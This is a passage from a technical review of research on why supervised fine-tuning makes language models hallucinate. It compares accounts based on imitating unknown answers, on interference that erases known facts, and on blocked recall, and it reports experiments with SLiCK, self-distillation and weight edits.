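The most direct test would use training data with no abstentions. One copy of a model would be trained on answers within its knowledge and another on the same number of answers beyond it, with the length and style of the answers held equal. If both copies then made equally many false claims about unfamiliar subjects, the unknown facts would not be the cause of hallucination, and the lack of "I don't know" targets would be the better explanation. UNIT-cut comes closest to this test. Removing doubtful claims cut false statements by about a third but did not make the model more likely to refuse. Unknown facts in the targets may therefore affect how much detail a model gives, while whether it declines to answer may depend on having examples of declining in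 the training data.

Schulman's prediction about copying a stronger model can also be tested. If small models trained on a large model's answers hallucinated no more than small models trained on equally good answers within their own knowledge, the mismatch between the training answers and the model's knowledge would matter less than Schulman and Gao supposed.

The view would also be less plausible if the extra errors fell mainly on questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Imitating a better-informed writer would not explain those errors. Kaplan and colleagues, who tested this explanation against others, attribute such errors to interference with stored facts.

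## The view that learning new facts damages facts already known

A network stores its facts in shared parameters, so learning new facts can disturb old ones. Kaplan and colleagues use this to explain why a fine-tuned model wrongly answers questions it used to get right. In both their explanation and the imitation argument, the harm comes from training examples that state facts the model didn't know. But if their explanation is right, these examples do harm only as the model learns them.

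### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Testing this requires an estimate of what the model knew beforehand. Gekhman and colleagues make this estimate with SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They ask the base model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions of the same kind with their answers. For each prompt, they collect one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and 16 answers with some randomness. They use these 170 answers to put the question in one of four categories.

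| Category | Greedy answers | Random answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

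The shares are for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on EntityQuestions, a large set of short questions built from the Wikidata database.

SLiCK counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so it sometimes misses a right answer that is worded differently. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were wrong. A later comparison of five fine-tuned models also supported the Unknown label, since none of them got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

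### New facts do harm once the model learns them

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on 6,142 questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and capitals. They varied the share of Unknown examples from none to all. After 50 epochs (passes over the data), the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions were about other subjects, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pretraining.

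The model learned the known examples quickly and the Unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point, deleting the Unknown examples hardly changed test accuracy. With further training, accuracy fell, and it fell most when the data contained the most Unknown examples. Long training alone didn't cause the drop, because a model trained for 50 epochs on only the known examples lost very little accuracy.

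A linear regression over all the runs and epochs summarises the pattern:

$$\text{test accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The fit is close, with an $R^2$ of 0.86. If half the examples are Unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3/2 = 4.15 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at early stopping (the epoch with the best score on a separate development set) to 38.8% after 50 epochs, a loss of 4.2 points. The regression alone can't separate the effect of learning Unknown examples from the effect of training longer, but the runs without those examples can.

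Training on nothing but Unknown examples did the most damage.

| Test questions | Number | Accuracy at early stopping | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 2,464 | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 2,699 | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | 1,856 | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 3,462 | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| All | 10,481 | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Of the questions that the model had once answered correctly under every prompt, it got about 980 fewer right at the end of training than at the early-stopping point.

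Training only on the facts the model knows best wasn't the best remedy here. A model trained on HighlyKnown examples alone reached 40.5% accuracy at early stopping, while one trained on MaybeKnown examples reached 43.6%. The second model was much better on MaybeKnown test questions and about as good on HighlyKnown ones. Training on WeaklyKnown examples was risky, because after 50 epochs accuracy on HighlyKnown questions had fallen from 95.0% to 73.5%.

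The damage also spread to seven kinds of fact that never appeared in the training data. On those, the regression gives +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones. Learning where unfamiliar places are can therefore make a model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge, which is the imitation argument. But damage to shared parameters could also spread between kinds of fact, so the result fits either explanation.

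### An early collapse in a small model

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that the damage came much sooner. They trained a small model of 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. Because they had made up every fact, they knew exactly which ones the model had seen. They then continued training on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, performance on the original people collapsed, before the model had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people.

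Mixing old biographies into the new data, a technique called replay, helped the model retain more about the original people but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people already in the pretraining data caused no comparable drop. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining, its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

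They attribute this damage to the model's overconfidence. As soon as the model learns facts about some people, it also begins to make confident wrong predictions about people it has not been trained on. Cross-entropy loss penalizes confident errors heavily, so the first stage of fine-tuning mostly corrects these errors and damages stored facts as it does so.

This is hard to reconcile with the PaLM 2-S result. After several epochs of training on only Unknown examples, that model still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping. The two experiments differ in model size, learning rate and type of text, and nobody has varied these one at a time to find out which matters.

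Zucchet and colleagues think the new facts corrupt what a language model's feed-forward layers hold. These layers process each token separately and seem to store facts. They alternate with attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. The researchers suspect the feed-forward layers because attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and because a toy network with no attention, trained to match random keys to values, showed the same collapse.

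### Known facts fall by 15 points

Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt the PaLM 2 experiment with open models, mainly Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They used four kinds of fact from EntityQuestions and trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown examples, leaving out the two categories in between. They measured forgetting on HighlyKnown questions that were not in the training data.

In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format and got nearly all the known training questions and 93% of the held-out ones right. Then it began to learn the new facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, levelling off once it had learned them. At the end, it got 99.0% of the known training questions, 94.6% of the Unknown ones and 78.0% of the held-out ones right. With the Unknown examples removed from training, held-out accuracy stayed high and finished at 95.8%.

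Accuracy fell more on less secure facts. On held-out MaybeKnown questions, it dropped from about 64% to 43%. On WeaklyKnown questions, the model did worst when it trained on HighlyKnown examples alone. Its accuracy fell from roughly 16% to under 5%, compared with about 14% after training on the full mixture. A model can therefore lose some facts without learning any new ones. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising only on easy facts may make weakly known ones harder to retrieve.

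Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, behaved the same way but lost somewhat less accuracy. Their held-out accuracy ended at 85–86%, compared with 95–97% without Unknown examples.

### Freezing parameters and self-distillation

If learning new facts makes a model forget facts it already knew, preventing that learning should prevent the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by freezing some of the parameters, which leaves them unchanged while the rest are trained. They also tried self-distillation, which lets the model learn the new facts but limits how much its output probabilities can change.

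| Training method (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All parameters, no Unknown examples | None to learn | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned the task, getting 94.6% of the known training questions right. Partial freezing gave results in between. When only one part of each feed-forward layer could change, the model learned 24.2% of the new facts and kept 88.3% of the held-out ones. In the 7–8B models, freezing everything except attention wasn't enough, and Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one type of matrix within the attention layers. Protecting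 old facts therefore depends on limiting how many new facts the model learns, and which layers to freeze depends on the model.

A developer who wants the model to learn the new facts can't use freezing. Self-distillation starts with one epoch on known examples only. A frozen copy of the model at that stage, the teacher, then supplies a second term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}.$$

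The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose the question is which country an unfamiliar town is in, the teacher gives the most probability to Italy and Spain, and the target is Greece. The SFT term alone would push the probability of Greece towards 100%. With the second term, the model can make Greece its top answer while keeping some probability on Italy and Spain, so it changes less than it would under the SFT term alone.

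Held-out accuracy then finished about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, while accuracy on the new facts was 1.2 points lower. Four methods that restrain the parameters did much worse, including weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero, and LoRA, which confines the update to small added matrices. At their best settings, the four left held-out accuracy between 80.4% and 83.4%. In a separate test with invented towns, Kaplan and colleagues applied the second term to just the 76 tokens with the highest probability under the teacher, and this worked as well as using the whole vocabulary. Using 76 random tokens had no effect. Keeping the probabilities of rival answers in proportion apparently protects old facts.

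### A test on ordinary instruction data

Real SFT data rarely consists of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. They measured quality by how often a larger model preferred the fine-tuned model's responses to reference responses. They measured forgetting on 229 HighlyKnown questions about the kinds of facts that occur in Alpaca.

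| Training method | Preferred responses | Known facts correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Under ordinary SFT, factual accuracy rose to 86.9% after three epochs and then fell by 7.4 points. Kaplan and colleagues took the preference scores from the fourth epoch because preference was highest there for ordinary SFT and self-distillation. A developer who used only the preference score to decide when to stop would have stopped one epoch after factual accuracy peaked, when most of the drop in accuracy had already happened.

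However, on 229 questions, 7.4 points is only 17 answers, and the final score is only 6 answers below the starting one. The preference scores come from 200 instructions and vary by 1 or 2 points between runs, so the gap between self-distillation and ordinary SFT could be noise. The experiment shows the pattern from the controlled tests in more realistic data, but the size of the effect there is uncertain.

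### Imitated answering, limited capacity or interference?

Kaplan and colleagues then tried to separate three reasons why new facts might do this damage. The model might be copying a habit of answering whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. It might have limited capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way.

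In one experiment, the model was taught which country each of a set of invented towns was in. Some towns had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question wording, countries and training were the same for both sets. If imitation or lack of room causes the damage to known facts, both sets should do similar damage. If interference causes it, the damage should depend on how much the new names resemble real ones.

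The model learned all the new facts in every condition. Training on a million towns with realistic names lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points, while training on a million with random identifiers lowered it by about 4. With fewer facts, the random identifiers lowered it by between 0 and 4 points. Replacing the country names with invented names or random labels made little difference, so the damage depended on the towns' names and very little on the answers.

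Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones to get intermediate degrees of resemblance. They measured resemblance as the average cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities. Each version had 10,000 new facts.

| Town names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
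| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence for interference, since the ordering was fixed before any training. Changes inside the model are also consistent with interference. Its representations of held-out places shifted by about 11% on a cosine measure when it learned realistic names, but by only about 5% when it learned random identifiers or learned realistic names with self-distillation.

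The case against the other two causes is weaker. Choosing among 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so the answers to a million questions amount to less than 8 million bits. That is very little for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the model was probably far from full. The experiment rules out lack of room as the reason for this forgetting, but it doesn't show what happens in a model close to its limit.

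A model can easily tell Loc_fcfb46ee from a place name, so if it learned to guess by imitation, it could have learned to do so only when it sees an identifier. Questions about Milan would then be unaffected. The imitation argument predicts equal damage only if guessing spreads evenly to every question. By contrast, under Kang and colleagues' "blind guess" hypothesis, a model guesses on questions it finds unfamiliar, and HighlyKnown questions are the least likely to be unfamiliar.

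### How Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the network's store of facts as an associative memory, a matrix that turns a representation of the subject into scores for the possible answers. Let the vector $k_x$, called a key, represent subject $x$, and let $u_y$ be the output direction for answer $y$. The memory adds up one product for each stored fact, and the score for answer $y$ comes from reading it with the subject's key:

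$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x,$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The model gives the answer with the highest score.

Now train it on a new fact with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. One step of SFT with learning rate $\eta$ adds

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top,$$

where $\bar u_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. This is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss again: the target's score goes up and the others go down in proportion to their probability. For some other subject $x_h$, the score of answer $y$ changes by

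$$u_y^\top \Delta W k_{x_h} = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle.$$

The first factor depends on the answers. The second, the overlap between the two subjects' keys, determines how much of the change reaches $x_h$.

Suppose Italy leads Greece by 2 points in the scores for Milan, and that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece over Italy by 1 point for Bergadena itself. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.7, Greece gains 0.7 points for Milan as well. After three such Greek towns it has gained 2.1, and the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, it would take more than 20 towns. (These numbers are invented.)

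In the experiment the new towns were spread over many countries, so many of the pushes cancelled out and left a random disturbance. Its size depends on the sum of squared overlaps between the held-out subject and all $M$ new subjects:

$$S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle^2.$$

Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the chance of forgetting rises with the size of this disturbance relative to the correct answer's lead,

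$$\frac{\eta}{m_h}\sqrt{\frac{S_h}{d}},$$

where $m_h$ is that lead before fine-tuning and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The model should forget more when it learns more facts, when their subjects resemble the old one, and when its old answer was only narrowly ahead. The last prediction fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown questions. The equations also suggest why self-distillation beats penalties on the parameters: it acts directly on the answer scores, whereas a penalty on the size of $\Delta W$ takes no account of which old subjects overlap with the new one.

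The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed, although Kaplan and colleagues measured them moving, and that no two new facts share an answer, although thousands of the invented towns shared a country. They claim only that it predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, and even that sometimes fails if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. A million random identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 would give an $S_h$ of about 200,000, some 40 times that of 10,000 realistic names with a similarity of 0.71. Yet the identifiers caused a loss of 4 points and the realistic names a loss of 10. Perhaps all the representations share a component that inflates the similarities without causing interference. The equation is better support for the idea that overlap matters than for any particular way of measuring it.

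### A rival account based on attention

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found the same kind of damage but explained it differently. They further pretrained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on facts about 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them and tested it on the other half. When every fine-tuning question about one attribute, such as university, concerned people who had not appeared in the model's earlier training, test accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy on other attributes and on real Wikidata questions fell by less.

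The mix of known and unknown examples mattered more than the total. When the training data included some known examples of the affected attribute, accuracy declined slowly until unknown ones dominated. When all the examples of that attribute were unknown, even a few did severe harm. A single straight line fitted to overall numbers, like the PaLM 2 regression, would not show this difference.

Dang and colleagues noticed that models with more forgetting had lower attention to the person's name at the start of an answer. They think learning unknown facts shifts attention from the name to the surrounding words. When they added a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to its original state, accuracy on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions recovered substantially. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the name fell even further, so the loss of attention can't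 be the whole cause. Zucchet and colleagues had found that attention patterns were stable in their much smaller model.

The wording of questions strongly affected how much performance fell. After training on a reasoning task with unknown facts, performance on that task dropped by 25.6%. On variants with similar wording, it dropped by 18.8% if the meaning was the same and 16.6% if it was different. On variants with different wording, the drops were only 6.7% and 5.9%, respectively. The Bergadena experiment doesn't separate these two kinds of resemblance, because Bergadena shares pieces of spelling with real places and the model also treats it as a place.

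The most practical finding is that ending training with known facts can recover lost accuracy. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, then on known ones, which made up the last 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and clearly beat that of a model trained on the same examples in shuffled order. Accuracy recovered even for attributes that the final 20% didn't cover, which suggests that the model still held many of the "lost" facts.

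### Which hallucinations forgetting can explain

Forgetting accounts for a limited share of the wrong answers in these experiments. The PaLM 2 model trained only on HighlyKnown examples learned no new facts, but it got just 0.6% of the 3,462 Unknown test questions right. Its training data contained no "I don't know" answers, so it presumably gave false answers to nearly all the rest. By comparison, learning the Unknown half of the mixed dataset lowered accuracy on the whole test by 4.2 points.

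The Bergadena experiment also does not refute the imitation argument about questions whose answers the model never knew, because Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy only on known facts. To test imitation, they would have needed to ask about real places unknown to the model and count how often it declined to answer before and after training. A model could easily have both problems, with interference causing it to answer wrongly about Milan and imitation causing it to invent an answer about an obscure village.

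These models nearly always answer, so accuracy and hallucination can rise together only on different sets of questions. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 questions about new facts and 1,000 about old ones, and before fine-tuning it gets none of the first group right and 930 of the second. With Kaplan and colleagues' final figures, it would get 946 and 780 right after fine-tuning. Its total would rise from 930 to 1,726, so it would hallucinate less over all 2,000 questions. The two groups have to be tested separately to show that accuracy rose on the new facts while errors rose on the old ones.

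Timing also limits how much this explanation can account for. PaLM 2-S did best after 5 to 10 epochs, before it had learned many of the Unknown examples, and the Alpaca model did best after three. Wei and colleagues' models stopped saying "I don't know" after a single pass, which is probably too soon for this kind of interference to have had much effect. The early collapse in the 44-million-parameter model makes that less certain.

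Most of the models tested are small. Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues went up to 8 billion. Nearly all the tests use answers of a few words, where changing one token can determine whether the answer is right. Becker and colleagues say their experiment on the share of known facts in longer replies reproduces Gekhman and colleagues' effect. But they counted false claims about every person and entity without checking which of those claims the base model would have got right, so their result could reflect imitation, forgetting or both.

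## The view that fine-tuning blocks recall of facts the model still holds

Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 points after fine-tuning. Training might have erased those facts, or the model might still have held them but failed to retrieve them. In their associative memory, which stores each fact as a product added to a matrix, a fact can survive even when the model answers wrongly. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece adds a new product and leaves the one linking Milan to Italy in place, so the model can answer that Milan is in Greece even though the matrix still contains its link to Italy.

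Some researchers think many wrong answers after fine-tuning are failures to recall facts the model still holds. This explanation applies whether or not the model could produce those facts before fine-tuning, but it can't account for false answers about facts the model never learned.

### Learning to ignore the name

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) describes one way fine-tuning could block recall of stored facts. A model asked for someone's occupation can use what it has stored about that person, or ignore the name and give a common occupation, such as actor. Training on examples about famous people makes the model rely more on names, because those names point strongly to the right answer. If the examples are about obscure people, the name helps little, and the model reduces its loss faster by relying on the wording of the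 question. It then relies on the wording for other people too, including some whose occupations it has stored.

They prove this for a transformer with a single attention layer. It reads a subject $s$ (the name) and a token $p$ that stands for the kind of question. Attention gives the subject a weight $\alpha$ and the question token the remaining $1-\alpha$, and the scores for all possible answers are

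$$z = \alpha\, W\phi(s) + (1-\alpha)\, W\phi(p),$$

where $\phi$ turns a token into a vector and the matrix $W$ holds the stored facts. The score that the subject alone gives to the right answer is the fact's "salience", which grows with the number of times the fact appears in pretraining.

In an invented example, a scientist's name gives "chemist" a 6-point lead over "actor", while the question token gives "actor" a 2-point lead. If both have a weight of 0.5, "chemist" wins by 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 points. If fine-tuning cuts the name's weight, $\alpha$, to 0.2 and raises the question token's to 0.8, "actor" wins by 0.4 points, although $W$ hasn't changed. "Actor" wins whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.25. For a less famous chemist, whose name gives only a 3-point lead, "actor" wins whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.4, so weakly stored facts are easier to block.

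The direction in which training moves $\alpha$ depends on the example. One step changes the attention matrix $W_{KQ}$ in proportion to

$$(s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}})\,\bigl(\phi(s) - \phi(p)\bigr)\,\phi(p)^\top.$$

Here $s_{\text{rel}}$ is the extra score that the subject gives the right answer compared with the model's current prediction, and $p_{\text{rel}}$ is the same quantity for the question token. Attention to the subject rises when $s_{\text{rel}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{rel}}$ and falls when it is smaller. The term with $\phi(p)$ on both sides affects every question of that kind, so the change carries over to people who aren't in the training data.

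### Training on famous and obscure subjects

Ghosal and colleagues first simulated this with a model trained from scratch on invented facts, some of which appeared far more often than others. After pretraining, the model could complete every fact in its original form. But fine-tuning on questions about the most common subjects gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on questions about the least common ones. The difference shrank when pretraining was longer or the facts appeared at more even frequencies. It can't have come from teaching the model new facts, because every fact in the fine-tuning data had appeared in pretraining.

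They then fine-tuned a pretrained language model on questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were all "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set covered popular subjects, such as the actor Vanessa Angel, and the other covered obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. The test questions had other answers, so a model that had only learned to reply "actor" would get them wrong. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, but the model trained on popular subjects did better on less popular ones.

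Ordinary datasets gave similar results. On history questions from MMLU, Llama 2 7B got 61.4% right after training on the examples it knew best, 55.6% after training on those it knew worst, and 58.8% after training on all of them. Training on the more popular half of the data gave an advantage of about 4 points on EntityQuestions and 6 on PopQA, another set of short factual questions. A random half did almost as well as the popular half, which fits the prediction that well-known examples offset the harm from obscure ones.

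These experiments show that obscure examples help less, but not that they block facts the model used to produce. Without fine-tuning, the prompted model scored only 20.1% on the controlled test, so even the obscure examples raised accuracy considerably. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023) had already reported both benefit and harm, and found that the harm can outweigh the benefit beyond a certain point.

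Popularity is also only a rough guide to what a model has stored. Pretraining may never have taught the model Wallock's occupation, so the damage could come from learning a new fact. The simulation rules out this possibility, but the tests on real models don't. Llama's attention to the subject's name did fall after training on obscure subjects, as the theory predicts. Dang and colleagues also saw a link between lower attention to names and wrong answers.

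### Facts that models hold but don't produce

Testing the view requires a way to detect a stored fact other than asking the model for it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used the model's internal state. They put about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and paired every correct answer with every wrong one. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a given score ranked the correct answer higher.

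Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained on separate questions to predict from the model's hidden state whether an answer is right.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine that is also called B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never generated "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The generation probability ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in three pairs, the "True" probability in five, and the probe in all eight.

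On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced the correct answer in 1,000 samples. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was always included among the candidates.

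A probe given the correct answer only has to recognise it. Partial knowledge, such as when an author wrote, might be enough to pick the author's name from a list but not to produce it, so the 40% probably overestimates what better prompting could recover.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for encoded facts without needing access to the model's internals. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article text preceding each fact. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete the statement, or answer a question about it, in more than half of its gradable responses. They counted it as known if the model passed the same threshold on four separate questions without the article. Two questions followed the article's direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Who played their first gig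 at the Boardwalk?").

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning. Rare facts accounted for much of the gap. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and recalled 63.3% of those it had encoded. For the most visited pages, it had encoded 99.5% of facts and recalled 84.6% of those.

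The definitions widen this gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as unknown after one failed question. The article's text may also help a model infer an answer it hasn't memorised. Even so, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions followed the article's direction, and 74% when they reversed it.

Both experiments show that finished models hold facts they don't produce. Neither compares a model before and after SFT, so the models might have failed to produce those facts before fine-tuning too.

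### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering cut the recall failures of the strongest models to 11–12% of facts. Reasoning let models trained for it recover 40–65% of the encoded facts they had missed, but only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Guessing or general cleverness alone probably wouldn't produce so large a difference.

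Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, measuring the chance that at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. Reasoning raised that chance for all three models on both question sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Most of the questions needed only a single fact, so there was little to work out step by step.

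Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on single answers was 26.2% on a checked version of SimpleQA, up from 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%. Very long filler helped less, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

The rest comes from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but got the right one after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning off. This recovered most of the improvement. However, the model may invent the intermediate facts. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when all the recalled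 facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions explain part of that difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts.

SFT could therefore block recall just by teaching a model to answer at once, as it probably did in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Some of the answers Llama lost there may have been facts it could recall only by writing something before it answered.

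### Do the lost facts come back?

If fine-tuning has only blocked recall of a fact, the model should be able to produce it again when given a different prompt, sampled more times, allowed to reason first, or briefly retrained on other facts. None of these should recover an erased fact, except by a lucky guess.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the retraining prediction. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the second fine-tuning, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

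To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each for one pass on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The people were invented, so the model couldn't infer one person's birthday from another's, and retraining couldn't supply the missing answers. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copy taken after 150 steps and to 96% for the one taken at the end, so almost all the apparent forgetting was a failure of recall. They conclude that the model had lost its ability to apply its knowledge to the task. Freezing the model's lowest layers while it learned about the new people raised its final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%.

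In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case using OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on documents stating new facts, either about invented people or about real products, and tracked 422 older facts, of which it initially recalled 87%. To look for blocked facts, they took each weight matrix's total change since the start of fine-tuning, found the strongest direction in that change and subtracted it from the fine-tuned weights.

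| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled, before → after edit | New facts recalled, before → after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% → 77% | 3% → 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% → 70% | 90% → 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% → 88% | 46% → 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% → 79% | 100% → 66% |

Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The removed direction made up only about 15% of a typical change (measured by its squared size), which makes it less likely that the edit restored erased facts by undoing part of the training. If training had overwritten each old fact separately, removing one shared direction would probably not have restored so many. The edit also did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. When unedited training on real products reached 66% on the new facts, the model recalled 72% of the old ones, compared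 with 79% after the edit.

Palit and colleagues attribute the blocked recall to a shift shared by all the new examples. The new answers were unlike the old ones, so training pushed the model towards the new kind of answer on every question. At the lowest point, a small transformer trained on invented biographies gave correct answers for only 12% of the old facts, but for 86% of the old facts, the right answer still ranked first among answers of the old kind. The model also underwent a slower loss specific to each fact, which removing the shared shift didn't repair.

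This mechanism differs from the one Ghosal and colleagues describe. In the small transformer, the weights that determine where attention goes accounted for 11% of the shift, and those that determine what information attention passes on accounted for 84%. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact without having learned to ignore the name.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, studied conventional SFT on five Llama models. They report that up to 90% of the parameter changes didn't improve the model's knowledge, and that reversing such changes could raise accuracy on factual questions. But reversing that much of the training could restore erased facts as well as blocked ones, so the result fits both the view that fine-tuning erases facts and the view that it blocks their recall.

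No one appears to have published the whole test on a conventionally pretrained model before and after ordinary question-and-answer SFT. Zheng and colleagues used invented facts, and Palit and colleagues trained on documents and edited weights. Wei and colleagues sampled many answers after SFT, but they used majority voting, which shows only whether the right answer is the most common one. It would miss a correct answer that the model gives once in 100 attempts.

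A full test would collect the questions that a model newly gets wrong after SFT, then try to recover the correct answers using the original prompt, repeated sampling, reasoning and brief retraining on other facts. It would need to do the same for questions the model had never answered correctly, since extra attempts and reasoning produce some right answers there too.

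## Whether supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain

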